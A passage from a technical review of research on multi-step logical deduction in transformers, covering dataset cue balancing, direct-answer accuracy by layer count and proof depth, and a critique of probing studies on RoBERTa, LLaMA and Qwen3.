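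They altered each training problem to reverse its answer while changing as little else as possible, instead of discarding problems until the statistics balanced. Suppose a problem has the fact A, the rules A→B and B→C, and the query C. Replacing B→C with D→C, where D is not provable, makes C unprovable without changing the number of rules or the number of times C appears. To make an unprovable query provable, they added a rule that completes a proof of the query and removed another rule with the same conclusion.

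The table shows how strongly several cues correlated with provability, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Cue | Rules-first, original | Rules-first, with altered copies | Truth-first, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.14 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Times the query appears | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
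| Rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The last column helps explain the collapse that Zhang and colleagues found. Some cues from rules-first problems predict the opposite answer in truth-first problems, so a model that relies on them does worse than one that ignores them. The strongest cue in the rules-first problems, the number of rules that conclude the query, also seems to have misled RuleTaker's models on the circuits.

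The balancing is incomplete. The correlations are small because the altered problems have roughly the opposite correlations to the originals, so the two halves cancel out. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model could learn to tell the halves apart and keep using the old cues on the originals.

They also used the full attention among the problem's tokens described earlier, and they trained the model both to answer directly and to write out a proof of the same problem. They blocked the direct answer from attending to the written proof. The two tasks share the same weights, so learning to write the steps can shape how the model computes the direct answer, but at test time the model computes that answer without using written steps.

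To separate the effects, they trained models with every combination of these changes, with and without feed-forward networks. On truth-first problems with up to 30 symbols and proof depth 6, training on written proofs raised the accuracy of direct answers by 18.9 points on average. Full attention over the problem added 8.4 points. The altered copies added 7.1 points in models that also trained on written proofs and made no difference in models that did not (−0.6). Feed-forward networks brought no consistent gain. Between proof depths 7 and 12, training on written proofs added only 5.3 points, less than the 9.2 points that the altered copies added in models trained on written proofs.

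Without any of these changes, the 8-layer model scored 87.9% on rules-first problems and 56.8% on truth-first ones, the same failure Zhang and colleagues reported. With all three changes, it scored 98.4% and 85.7%. The model trained on the altered copies alone scored only 55.7% on rules-first problems, the kind it had trained on. It could learn almost nothing without the cues, so much of the original 87.9% probably came from them.

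The altered copies help even without extra data. When Vompa and Tammet halved the number of original problems to keep the total the same, the average truth-first score rose from 76.9% to 85.1%.

### Layer count and premises per rule

The deepest problems matter most for probing, but averaging over proof depths 0 to 6 makes the results on them hard to see. This table therefore shows direct-answer accuracy (in per cent) at depth 6 only, for models trained with all three changes. The first three columns of scores are for rules-first problems.

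| Layers | One premise per rule | Two premises | Three premises | Truth-first, one to three premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 68 | 59 | 53 |
| 4 | 92 | 77 | 60 | 57 |
| 8 | 95 | 93 | 81 | 62 |

Extra premises hurt the shallower models most, as they did at proof depth 5, but the last column is more important. The 8-layer model averages about 85% on truth-first problems but only 62% at proof depth 6. Although it has enough layers for six rounds of forward chaining, whatever it does instead works mainly on shallow problems. On truth-first problems, it therefore usually has no sixth step for a probe to find.

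On one-premise rules, the two-layer model scored about 86% at proof depths 2, 4 and 6. Its score at depth 5 was also too high for a model with only two layers. If the model ran out of layers partway through a chain, its accuracy should fall as the chain grows. The steady accuracy seems much more likely to come from a cue that the balancing did not remove, such as how densely the rules connect the facts to the query.

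### From 8 layers to 128

Vompa and Tammet then added layers but kept the same training data. The next table gives percentage accuracy on truth-first problems with up to 30 symbols, for direct answers and for answers after a written proof.

| Layers | Direct, proof depth 0–6 | Written, proof depth 0–6 | Direct, proof depth 7–12 | Written, proof depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
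| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Within the trained range, the gap between direct and written answers is almost gone by 32 layers. More training did not make up for having fewer layers, since four times as many passes over the data improved the 8-layer model only from 85.7% to 87.2%.

Going from 8 layers to 16 removed most of the gap up to proof depth 6 but did not help beyond the trained range, at depths 7 to 12, where accuracy went from 62.7% to 60.3%. Sixteen layers are enough for twelve rounds of forward chaining, so a lack of layers can't be the whole reason for the low accuracy there. The model seems to have learned something that fits proofs of up to six steps, rather than a single step that it can repeat.

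The 128-layer model reaches 93.2% on the longer proofs, but Vompa and Tammet still conclude that written steps are necessary for extrapolation, because direct answers stay about five points behind answers with written steps on these problems. Accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with the number of layers, as a 96-layer model scored 77.8%, below the 64-layer one. On larger problems, with up to 60 symbols, the 128-layer model's direct answers fell to 78.0% beyond proof depth 6.

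These models are therefore reasonable places to look for deep intermediate conclusions, at least up to proof depth 6. Their layer-by-layer readouts are stronger evidence than readouts from a model that has only passed a test on data like its training data. Past proof depth 6, the evidence comes mostly from the deepest models.

### Recent tests on long deductions

Researchers have also left short proofs out of training instead of long ones. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned T5 and GPT models on syllogisms, including a task where the model outputs the set of premises an inference needs without writing out a chain of conclusions. Models trained without the longest inferences lost only a little accuracy as length increased, but those trained without the shortest did poorly on them, even though models trained on all lengths handled them almost perfectly. A long chain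 contains shorter ones, so a model that works through it step by step should also do well on the short cases.

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) introduces a dataset of over 23 million propositional logic statements with proofs, built to study what written reasoning adds when test proofs are longer than training proofs. The paper separates the number of steps a proof needs from the variety of statements in a task. Written reasoning can help most when the variety is large. When proofs need many steps, the written reasoning gets long, and models that depend on it can perform poorly on long inputs.

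Tests of large commercial models usually allow written reasoning, so they are a poor measure of how much deduction a model can do in one forward pass. When Vompa and Tammet made open models of around 30 billion parameters answer without written reasoning, accuracy on truth-first problems was at chance by proof depth 2.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives models formal proofs to check, or proofs with parts masked, so the input already contains written steps. If a model had a 99% chance of checking each step correctly, independently of the others, it would get through 10 steps without error 90% of the time, but 50 steps only 61% of the time. Accuracy at checking proofs held up better than this calculation predicts. On masked proofs, most of the ten best models did worse as the proofs got longer, but accuracy fell slowly for the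 top four and hardly at all for Google's Gemini 3.1.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) found a much steeper decline. Eight reasoning models were given programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, with proof depths from 0 to 22. The models could write at least 64,000 tokens before answering. Each program came with one provable and one unprovable query, so counting the rules in a program could not reveal the answer. Most models were near chance beyond depth 10. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stayed accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

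A proof depth of 20 requires much more work here than in a simple chain, because rules often have several premises, every rule and fact is part of the proof, and the largest programs run to about 62,000 tokens. To separate proof depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different proof depths about the same programs, each around 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at proof depth 0 to 68.3% at proof depth 10. The same models had scored 99.1% at proof depth 0 in the original test, where the programs for these look-up questions were only about 130 tokens long. They estimate that length and proof depth affect accuracy about equally.

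As proofs got longer, several models also answered "unprovable" more often, whatever the query. RuleTaker's look-up model had a similar habit, which would have looked like skill on a test with mostly unprovable queries. At proof depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable, but according to an automated analysis of its reasoning summaries, it identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. In another 21, it attributed the failure to a statement that the program does prove.

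## Early layer-by-layer studies on RuleTaker and ProofWriter

In 2023, two groups studied which layers models use to answer questions of this kind. Pirozelli and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the hidden states of RoBERTa-large, the model that Clark and colleagues had tested on RuleTaker. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tried to recover the proof from the attention weights of Meta's LLaMA. Both models are now several generations old, and neither study could determine whether later layers hold deeper inferences.

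### The verdict at each layer of RoBERTa-large

RoBERTa-large puts a special marker token in front of its input. Fine-tuning trains the model so that a classifier can read the answer from this token's hidden state after the last layer. Pirozelli and colleagues put a classifier on the same token at 25 points, the input to the first layer and the output of each of the 24 layers. At the input to the first layer, the token's vector contains no information from the rest of the text, so it is identical for every problem and a classifier can only guess.

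Verdict accuracy on RuleTaker stayed low through the early layers and rose late, but it rose early on SimpleLogic, a set of random Horn-clause problems that Zhang and colleagues built. Without fine-tuning, a classifier on the model's output scored 50.01% on RuleTaker and 61.19% on SimpleLogic. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 99.44% and 92.35%.

An early rise could mean that the model finishes its deductions quickly, but it more likely means that the model uses a cue to the answer. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest the number of premises. Their use of the balanced version of SimpleLogic weakens that explanation, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the link between the number of rules and the answer for problems with up to 80 rules, which make up about 90% of the data. Even if every query in the remaining 10% were provable, a model that only counted rules would score about 55%, less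 than the untuned model's 61.19%. The balancing left other cues in place, including the number of facts and the average length of the rules, which a few layers of attention could plausibly pick up.

A model can derive conclusions before a classifier on its first token can detect them, so the late rise on RuleTaker doesn't show when the model completes its proofs. The forward-chaining BERT that Zhang and colleagues built by hand stores each round's results with the symbols they concern, and only its last layer copies the query's result to the first token. A classifier on that token should therefore score at chance until the last layer, whether the query needs one step or ten. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a model to move the answer there sooner, because the loss depends only on the final output.

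Pirozelli and colleagues decode the verdict, not proof depth. Accuracy averaged over a whole test set mixes look-ups with five-step proofs. Decoding verdicts on one-step questions several layers earlier than verdicts on five-step questions would have been some evidence of layer-by-layer deduction. A single curve of accuracy by layer can't provide that evidence, because it would also rise if one cue gradually became easier to decode.

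The model fine-tuned on RuleTaker also transferred poorly to LogicNLI, a dataset of first-order logic problems with four possible answers. It scored 99.44% on RuleTaker but 36.01% on LogicNLI, where guessing would score about 25%. Part of the drop may come from LogicNLI's logic, which goes beyond RuleTaker's, so this is a less clean test than moving between rules-first and truth-first problems, where the logic stays the same. Still, the poor transfer makes it hard to treat the model's late layers as the place where general deduction happens.

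### Recovering the proof from attention

Hou and colleagues probed attention weights instead of hidden states. They used their method, MechanisticProbe, to test whether these weights reveal which sentences the model used in its proof and in what order.

Unlike the proof graphs described earlier, their proof trees have only sentences from the input as nodes, so the nodes include rules but not derived conclusions. For the question "Is Fiona green?", the fact "Fiona is cold" has height 0 and the rule "cold people are green" has height 1. All the other sentences are useless for this question.

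The probe has two sub-tasks. It first decides for each sentence whether it belongs to the proof, and then predicts the height of each sentence that does. Hou and colleagues write this as

P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A),

where G is the tree, V the set of sentences in it, and A the attention weights. The second sub-task starts from the correct set V, so mistakes in the first don't carry over.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and produces millions of attention weights for a text of only 100 tokens. To reduce this number, Hou and colleagues keep only the attention from the question to each sentence, average it over the heads in each layer, and pool it over the tokens of each sentence. They also drop the attention in layers that the model can do without, which are the top 13 for the prompted model. This leaves 19 numbers per sentence, one for each remaining layer.

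A nearest-neighbour classifier then gives each sentence the most common label among the cases with the most similar numbers. It has no weights to train, which limits how much of the task it can learn by itself.

Hou and colleagues measure its performance with F1, which combines the share of correct labels among those the probe assigns with the share of true cases it finds. They average F1 over the classes, so that the few useful sentences count as much as the many useless ones. Finally, they compare the result with the same probe on a LLaMA with random weights:

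score = (F1 on the model − F1 on the random model) / (1 − F1 on the random model).

A score of 0 means that the trained model's attention is no more informative than a random network's, and 1 means perfect recovery. With 24 sentences, for example, the selection F1 was 53.25% for the prompted model and 48.40% for the random one, so the score is (53.25 − 48.40) / (100 − 48.40), or about 0.09. Comparing against a random network at least controls for what can be predicted from a sentence's position alone.

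### Results for LLaMA-7B

Hou and colleagues tested LLaMA with four solved examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning its attention weights on ProofWriter. The model answered directly in both cases. The table shows scores in per cent for questions of proof depth 1.

| Sentences in the problem | Accuracy, prompted | Selection score, prompted | Selection score, fine-tuned | Height score, prompted | Height score, fine-tuned |
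|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

The fine-tuned model answered every question correctly, yet with 24 sentences its selection score was only 17%. If it deduced the answers, it must have found the right fact and the right rule, so the probe misses most of how it found them. Averaging over heads may be one reason. If two or three of a layer's 32 heads pick out the useful sentences, averaging them with the other heads can hide their signal.

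Another possible reason is that the method discards attention between the sentences of the theory. In Vompa and Tammet's sketch, a rule's tokens attend to the facts that match its premises, and Hou and colleagues leave this attention out. They found that leaving it out made little difference for GPT-2 on a task with numbers, but that is weak evidence about tasks with facts and rules.

They also ran the probe on school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), and the pattern reversed. At proof depth 1, LLaMA's selection score was 97.5%, but its accuracy was only 56.3%. A high selection score is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for correct answers.

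The height scores look much better, but on ProofWriter the task is easier than it sounds. At proof depth 1, the sentences at height 0 are facts and the one at height 1 is a rule, so the probe only has to tell "Fiona is cold" from "cold people are green". A trained language model may well attend differently to facts and rules for reasons unrelated to proofs. The random model doesn't control for this because it never learned to distinguish them. A better control would test whether the same probe can separate facts from rules among the sentences that the proof doesn't use. If it did so just as well, the height score would be measuring wording.

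The height score is also uninformative for problems with two sentences. Hou and colleagues list it as 100%, but the random model's F1 is 100% too, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

Attention weights also may not show what a model uses. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued this in *Attention is not Explanation* after finding that very different attention patterns produced the same predictions.

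### The layers at which the scores level off

To see at which layer the information appears, Hou and colleagues gave the probe the attention from layer 1 only, then from layers 1 and 2, and so on. The probe's score levels off when further layers add nothing it can use. This cumulative method measures something different from probing each layer by itself.

For the prompted LLaMA on ProofWriter, the selection score levelled off at layer 2, while the height score kept rising until the middle layers. This held for problems with 4 to 20 sentences, and the selection score also levelled off first on the ARC questions. When Hou and colleagues scored the two heights separately, the probe identified sentences at height 0 by layer 2 and those at height 1 only in the middle layers.

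They conclude that LLaMA first finds the useful sentences and then reasons with them step by step. The order fits that account, but a selection score that stops improving at layer 2 isn't necessarily good, and on long problems it levels off near 10%. Layer 2 is also very early for hidden states to encode that a question needs a rule, rather than that the two share a word. "Fiona is cold" and "Is Fiona green?" both contain "Fiona", and "cold people are green" shares "green" with the question. At proof depth 1, matching words like this may find much of the proof.

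### Accuracy and robustness

Hou and colleagues then tested whether the probe scores are related to the model's accuracy. They drew 2,048 random sets of 64 to 128 ProofWriter questions and computed the prompted model's accuracy and both probe scores on each set. The height score correlated with accuracy at 0.71, and the selection score at 0.27.

A correlation of 0.71 is substantial, and problem length does not seem to explain it. In the table, accuracy and the height score both fall as problems get longer, but the selection score falls even faster. If length were behind the correlation, the selection score should track accuracy closely too. The two probe scores were also almost uncorrelated with each other. Something else about the questions, or about how the model handles them, seems to link the height score to right answers. It could be how clearly the model separates facts from rules,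 which would help it answer but would not show that it works through them in order.

Hou and colleagues tested robustness by negating a useless sentence in each problem, wrapping it in "That … is false", which leaves the right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high. They take this as evidence that the model is more reliable when its attention reflects the proof. The drop supports this interpretation, but an irrelevant change should not improve the answers, so the rise suggests that differences of a few points here may be noise.

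The prompted model was also sensitive to the number of examples in the prompt. It scored about 50% on ProofWriter with no examples and about 53% with eight, so the results depend on a setting in which LLaMA happened to do well.

### Removing attention heads from GPT-2

These results don't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Hou and colleagues tested that by removing attention heads, but only in the 12-layer GPT-2 and only on a task without any logic, which was to output the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each k from 1 to 8, and the copies scored between 91% and 99.6%.

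In this task the k smallest numbers are the useful ones, and the k-th smallest is the root of the tree. The probe worked much better than on ProofWriter, with selection scores of 77% to 94% and height scores of 88% to 98%. The selection score was already good in the first few layers, but the height score was not high until layer 10.

Some attention heads attend mainly to numbers of a particular rank, such as the second smallest, and others to a particular position in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank, about 14 of 144, caused a large drop in accuracy. Removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference, and for k = 1 the model still did well with 90% of them removed.

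Hou and colleagues call this a causal relationship between their probe scores and performance. It shows that the model needs the heads that carry the probe's signal. But any method of finding the second smallest number has to compare sizes, so heads sensitive to size would matter whether or not the model follows the tree.

A harder version of the task gives better evidence for two successive stages. With 64 numbers and k up to 32, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 15%. The selection score stayed above 30% throughout, but the height score dropped to zero at around k = 20. The copies that failed could still roughly narrow down the candidates but could no longer choose among them, as expected if choosing comes second and depends on the narrowing.

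### The proofs they left out

The main restriction is that Hou and colleagues kept only the ProofWriter questions of proof depth 0 and 1, about 70% of the data. At most, the results can therefore show that the model selects statements before combining them. They can't show that a second inference happens in a later layer than the first, because none of these questions needed one.

They left out the deeper proofs because the correct tree becomes ambiguous. In their example, the fact is that Erin is cold, and the rules are that cold people are rough and rough people are white. To decide whether Erin is white, a model could first derive that she is rough (forward chaining) or first combine the two rules (rule composition). The annotated tree uses the first order, but nobody knew which one LLaMA follows.

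The ambiguity that ruled out these questions is worth resolving in a study of layers. One could have scored the probe against both orders and compared the results. This was feasible, with nearly 15,000 test questions at proof depths 2 to 5 and a fine-tuned LLaMA that answered every question correctly at depths 2 and 3. Zhong and colleagues later kept the deeper ProofWriter questions, up to depth 5, and probed hidden states instead of attention.

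## Trained probes that predict proof depth from hidden states

Zhong and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2026 as *From Chains to DAGs* and later renamed it *LLMs Think with DAGs*. *From Chains to DAGs* left interventions on the model to future work. *LLMs Think with DAGs* adds a steering experiment, which changes the hidden states directly. Both versions include the probes, the baselines and the layer-by-layer results.

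Probes reportedly predict the proof depth of shallow statements best from earlier layers and that of deep statements best from later layers. In a large pretrained model, this shift would be the most direct sign yet of layer-by-layer deduction. The probes recover some information about proof depth, but the evidence for the shift across layers is much weaker because of how it was measured.

### One forward pass per statement

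The main model is Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer open model from Alibaba. For every statement in a ProofWriter proof, Zhong and colleagues take the full theory, add the statement on a new line, and run the text through the frozen model. Fiona's proof takes six runs, with the same theory each time followed by "Fiona is cold", "Fiona is green" and so on. At each layer, they average the hidden states h of the statement's n tokens:

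z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

The probes use only these averages.

In this set-up the model receives the conclusion "Fiona is red" as text, so it doesn't have to produce it and at most works out whether it follows. Checking this could still take a chain of inferences, so a statement of proof depth 4 might need more layers than one of proof depth 1. But the model processes each of the six statements in a separate forward pass, so a shift across layers wouldn't show that any single pass derives them in order.

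The input also leaves out the query, although the labels depend on it. "Charlie is big" has a label of 2 in the proof that Charlie is quiet, but the theory doesn't indicate that the query is about quietness. The probe can therefore recover only the part of the label that the theory determines by itself.

This probably makes little difference for most of the test set. Zhong and colleagues count 6,026, 4,816, 3,575, 2,342 and 1,145 pairs of test statements whose proof depths differ by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. These counts are close to the 5:4:3:2:1 ratio that graphs with exactly one statement at each proof depth from 0 to 5 would give. In such graphs, a statement's label normally equals its forward-chaining round.

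### The three probes

Each statement's label is its longest-path count, (largest L in the graph) − L(v), where L(v) is the length of the longest path from statement v to the final answer.

The probe for proof depth is linear and gives each statement a single score, w·z, with no constant added. Its training uses pairs of statements u and v from the same proof, where u is exactly one step deeper than v. The loss for a pair is

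ln(1 + e^−(score(u) − score(v))).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the deeper statement scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Training reduces the loss by giving deeper statements higher scores.

The other two probes work on pairs. Both start from |z_u − z_v|, the size of the difference between the two averaged hidden states, entry by entry. One takes a weighted sum of these differences to predict the distance between the statements, which is the length of the longest path from one to the other. It trains on squared error and skips pairs with no path between them. The adjacency probe takes another weighted sum and converts it to a probability that an arrow joins the two statements directly:

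P(adjacent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·|z_u − z_v|)).

Again the model never sees the two statements together. The probe compares hidden states from separate runs, and can only use how they differ.

Zhong and colleagues score the first two probes by computing a rank correlation within each graph and averaging it over graphs. The correlation is 1 if the predictions are in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is random. They use F1 for adjacency.

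### Rebuilding the proof graph

They then combine the three predictions to draw a graph. The statement with the highest predicted proof depth becomes the final answer, and arrows can only run from a statement with lower predicted depth to one with higher predicted depth, so the graph can't contain a loop. Each statement except the final answer gets its most probable outgoing arrow. They add any other arrow if its predicted distance is below one threshold and its probability of adjacency is above another. They choose both thresholds on separate development data.

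The method is given the statements in the correct proof. In the Fiona example, it gets six statements and has to find which 7 of the 15 possible pairs are connected by arrows. It doesn't have to work out that Fiona being kind is irrelevant. Hou and colleagues' probe did badly at identifying irrelevant statements in long problems.

Most of the graph can be rebuilt from the correct order alone. In the test set, arrows join 90% of the pairs whose proof depths differ by 1, and these arrows make up 82% of all arrows. Drawing an arrow between every such pair, using only the correct proof depths, would give an F1 of about 0.86. A well-rebuilt graph is therefore mostly further evidence that the probe has the order right. It is weaker evidence that the hidden states represent branches and merges, which distinguish a DAG from a chain.

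### The peak near layer 25

Before Qwen3-14B writes anything, all three scores rise quickly through the early layers, stay high over a broad middle band with a peak around layer 25, and decline mildly towards the end. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the last layers may turn to objectives that have less to do with the structure of the reasoning, but they call this speculative. (They also follow the scores while the model writes out its reasoning.)

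One worked example shows this rise. At layer 0, the order of the statements is jumbled and many arrows are wrong. By layer 8, the method places the final answer at the deep end and the stated fact before three of the intermediate conclusions, but it draws too many arrows because these conclusions have similar scores. At layer 15, three of the intermediate conclusions are in the right relative order. Layer 22 gives the best graph, with five of the six true arrows, few false ones and an almost perfect order.

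The order at layer 28 is the same as at layer 22, but the longest true arrow is missing and several false ones have returned. Layers 34 and 40 add more false arrows. In this example, the late decline is a loss of detail about which statements connect, while the rough order remains.

### Three baselines

In the node-only baseline, Zhong and colleagues leave out the theory and run only the statement through the model. The probe then scores much lower, though still better than random guessing, and its scores are mostly flat across layers. The baseline tests whether the probe relies only on which trait a statement mentions, since ProofWriter reuses a small set of traits and some might tend to come late in proofs. If the probe had learned only that "nice" is often a final answer, removing the theory would have made no difference.

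The bag-of-words baseline replaces the hidden states with simple features of the words and does worse still. When the labels were shuffled to test whether the probes could fit anything at all, the rank correlations fell to about zero at every layer, and adjacency F1 fell close to that of a random method. The probes therefore don't seem to have scored well by overfitting, which a single weighted sum over thousands of numbers can do.

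These baselines are good evidence that Qwen3-14B's hidden states contain information about proof depth that comes from reading the theory. That information may not come from deduction, because a simpler relation between statement and theory, such as whether the statement appears in the theory word for word, would also pass all three. The baselines also apply only to the overall scores, and Zhong and colleagues give none for the shift from shallow to deep statements.

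### Other models and GSM8K

The rise and the middle-layer peak appear throughout the Qwen3 family. They also appear in K2-Think (32 billion parameters), Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained for reasoning, and Llama-3.2-3B. The late layers vary more.

The probe also recovers better graphs from larger Qwen3 models. Even before the models write anything, it scores higher on the versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters than on those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the difference. Larger models have longer hidden states, which give the probe more weights to fit, but the probe failed when trained on shuffled labels from the 14-billion-parameter model, whose hidden states are the longest of the five.

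Zhong and colleagues repeated the analysis on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one problem, Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age in 3 years, and Ernesto is 11 now. In the worked solution, Ernesto will be 14 in 3 years, so Jayden will be 7 then and is 4 now. GSM8K has no proof graphs, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini extract the statements and the arrows between them from each worked solution. They kept the graphs with a proof depth of at least 5.

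On GSM8K, whose problems are very different from ProofWriter's, the scores again peaked in the middle layers. They were generally higher than on ProofWriter, and the node-only and bag-of-words baselines were also slightly stronger. The stronger baselines make sense, because "Jayden is 4 years old now" sounds more like an answer than "Ernesto is 11 years old" does, whereas ProofWriter's statements all look alike. The GSM8K results aren't broken down by proof depth, so they don't test the shift.

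### The diagonal

To look for the shift, Zhong and colleagues group ProofWriter statements by their true proof depth, from 0 to 5. For each group and layer, they average the absolute difference between predicted and true depth. They can't use rank correlation within a group because all its statements have the same label.

A heat map of these errors has a diagonal band because the error is lowest in earlier layers for shallow statements and in later layers for deep ones. In the late layers, predictions improve for deep statements but get slightly worse for shallow ones. The paper interprets this as a shift in emphasis across layers, with deeper layers improving their representation of deeper reasoning steps.

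The ranking loss contains only differences between scores, not differences between scores and labels, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't set the spacing between scores to 1 per step. For Fiona's statements, scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 match the labels perfectly and give a loss of 0.31 per pair. Scores of 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 give a lower loss, 0.05, although they are wrong by 5 on average.

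Leaving out the constant term doesn't fix the offset. Qwen3 lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so the hidden states over "Fiona is" are identical in all six of Fiona's runs and add the same amount to each average. Call everything the six averages share m, and call the rest r. Then

score(v) = w·m + w·r_v, but score(u) − score(v) = w·(r_u − r_v).

The shared term w·m cancels out of the loss but stays in the prediction as an offset. Its value depends on how training started and how much w overlaps with m. Since m changes from layer to layer, the offset can too.

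A change in the probes' offset from layer to layer can produce a diagonal on its own. Suppose an early-layer probe predicts 1 for every statement and a late-layer probe predicts 4 for every statement. Neither prediction carries any information about proof depth. The table gives the errors of these two probes and of two others that rank all six statements correctly but space their scores only 0.2 apart.

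| True proof depth | Early layer, always 1 | Late layer, always 4 | Early layer, scores 0.8 to 1.8 | Late layer, scores 3.2 to 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

With the constant probes, errors are lower at the early layer for statements of proof depth 0 to 2 and at the late layer for depths 3 to 5. Adding intermediate layers whose probes predict 2 and 3 would fill in the band of low errors. From the early layer to the late one, errors rise for shallow statements as they fall for deep ones, the same trade-off that Zhong and colleagues interpret as a change in emphasis.

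The problem would not arise if they had calibrated the predictions, for example by fitting a straight line from scores to labels at each layer before measuring the errors. They don't describe such a step or link to code that might include one. They do explain in an appendix how they rescale the adjacency results, so they probably used the raw scores for proof depth.

The heat map itself is weak evidence for the other side. Its diagonal would not be clean if the scores had fallen far outside the range from 0 to 5, or drifted down across layers instead of up, as raw scores could have. Perhaps Zhong and colleagues rescaled the scores without mentioning it, or used another probe for this figure.

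Zhong and colleagues also trained a probe that has the same form as the ranking probe but minimises the squared difference between prediction and label, so a wrong offset or scale raises its loss. It ordered statements about as well as the ranking probe, although its ordering was less stable in the final layers. A third probe, which classified statements by proof depth, was worse at identifying the final answer. Zhong and colleagues compare the three by rank correlation and by how often they identify the final answer, but not by error at each proof depth.

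### What the rank correlation adds

The rising rank correlation rules out the constant probes in the table, which give every statement the same score and so have no order to correlate with the labels. The real probes order statements increasingly well up to about layer 25. But the other two probes in the table have a rank correlation of 1 at both layers and still produce the diagonal, so the diagonal could come entirely from the offset even if a probe orders statements well at each layer.

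Rank correlation also doesn't show which statements the probe can tell apart. Suppose a proof has one statement at each proof depth from 0 to 5. If the probe can only separate the stated fact from the five derived conclusions, and gives all five the same score, the rank correlation is 0.65. If it can only separate the three shallowest statements from the three deepest, the correlation is 0.88. A curve that climbs from 0.65 to 0.88 could mean that the probe is placing deeper statements later, or that its scores are becoming less noisy at all proof depths at once.

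The worked example doesn't support the diagonal very well. The final answer, which is the deepest statement, was in its correct place by layer 8, but the order of the intermediate conclusions didn't settle until about layer 22. In this example, the two ends of the order settled before the middle. One example isn't enough to rule out the diagonal, and some cue might have made the final answer stand out.

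A probe may not predict absolute proof depth reliably, even when trained on it directly. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had language models find paths through small trees of numbered nodes, and fitted a regression to predict each node's level in the tree from hidden states. These levels are not proof depths, but the method resembles the squared-error probe. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the predictions were best at around layers 25 to 35, and were clearly better when the model had found the correct path.

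Dawes and colleagues then applied probes trained on trees with one or two levels below the root to trees with three or four. Predicted distances between nodes still correlated well with the true ones, but predicted levels correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that distance can be inferred from two nodes alone, but an absolute level needs a stable reference to the root. If this reference moves between trees, it could also move between layers, which is a reason to compare statements within the same proof.

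### Arrows that span several steps

A second heat map avoids the offset problem. Zhong and colleagues group pairs of statements by the difference in their proof depths and measure how well the adjacency probe separates pairs with an arrow from pairs without one. They use average precision, which depends only on the order of the scores. The probe detects arrows between neighbouring proof depths in earlier layers than arrows that span more steps.

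An arrow that spans five steps always ends at a statement of proof depth 5, while one that spans a single step can be anywhere in the proof. So the pattern fits the idea that later layers hold deeper inferences, and supports that idea better than the diagonal in the errors does.

But the groups are hard to compare. Among pairs one step apart, an arrow joins 90%, so random scores would have an average precision of about 0.90. For pairs five steps apart, random scores would average 0.08, and that group has only 88 arrows. Zhong and colleagues therefore rescale each group's results so that its worst layer is 0 and its best layer is 1. A gain from 0.90 to 0.92 then looks as large as a gain from 0.08 to 0.60, and noise in a small group can change which layer looks best.

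It's also unclear why a longer span should take more deduction. "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is nice" are four steps apart, but the arrow between them comes from the single rule that anyone green and red is nice. In principle, the model could link the two by finding that rule, without going through young, smart and red.

### Tests that would decide it

The easiest check would be to redraw the heat map of errors for the probes trained on shuffled labels. Those probes have no useful information, so if their errors also formed a diagonal, the offset would be the likely cause.

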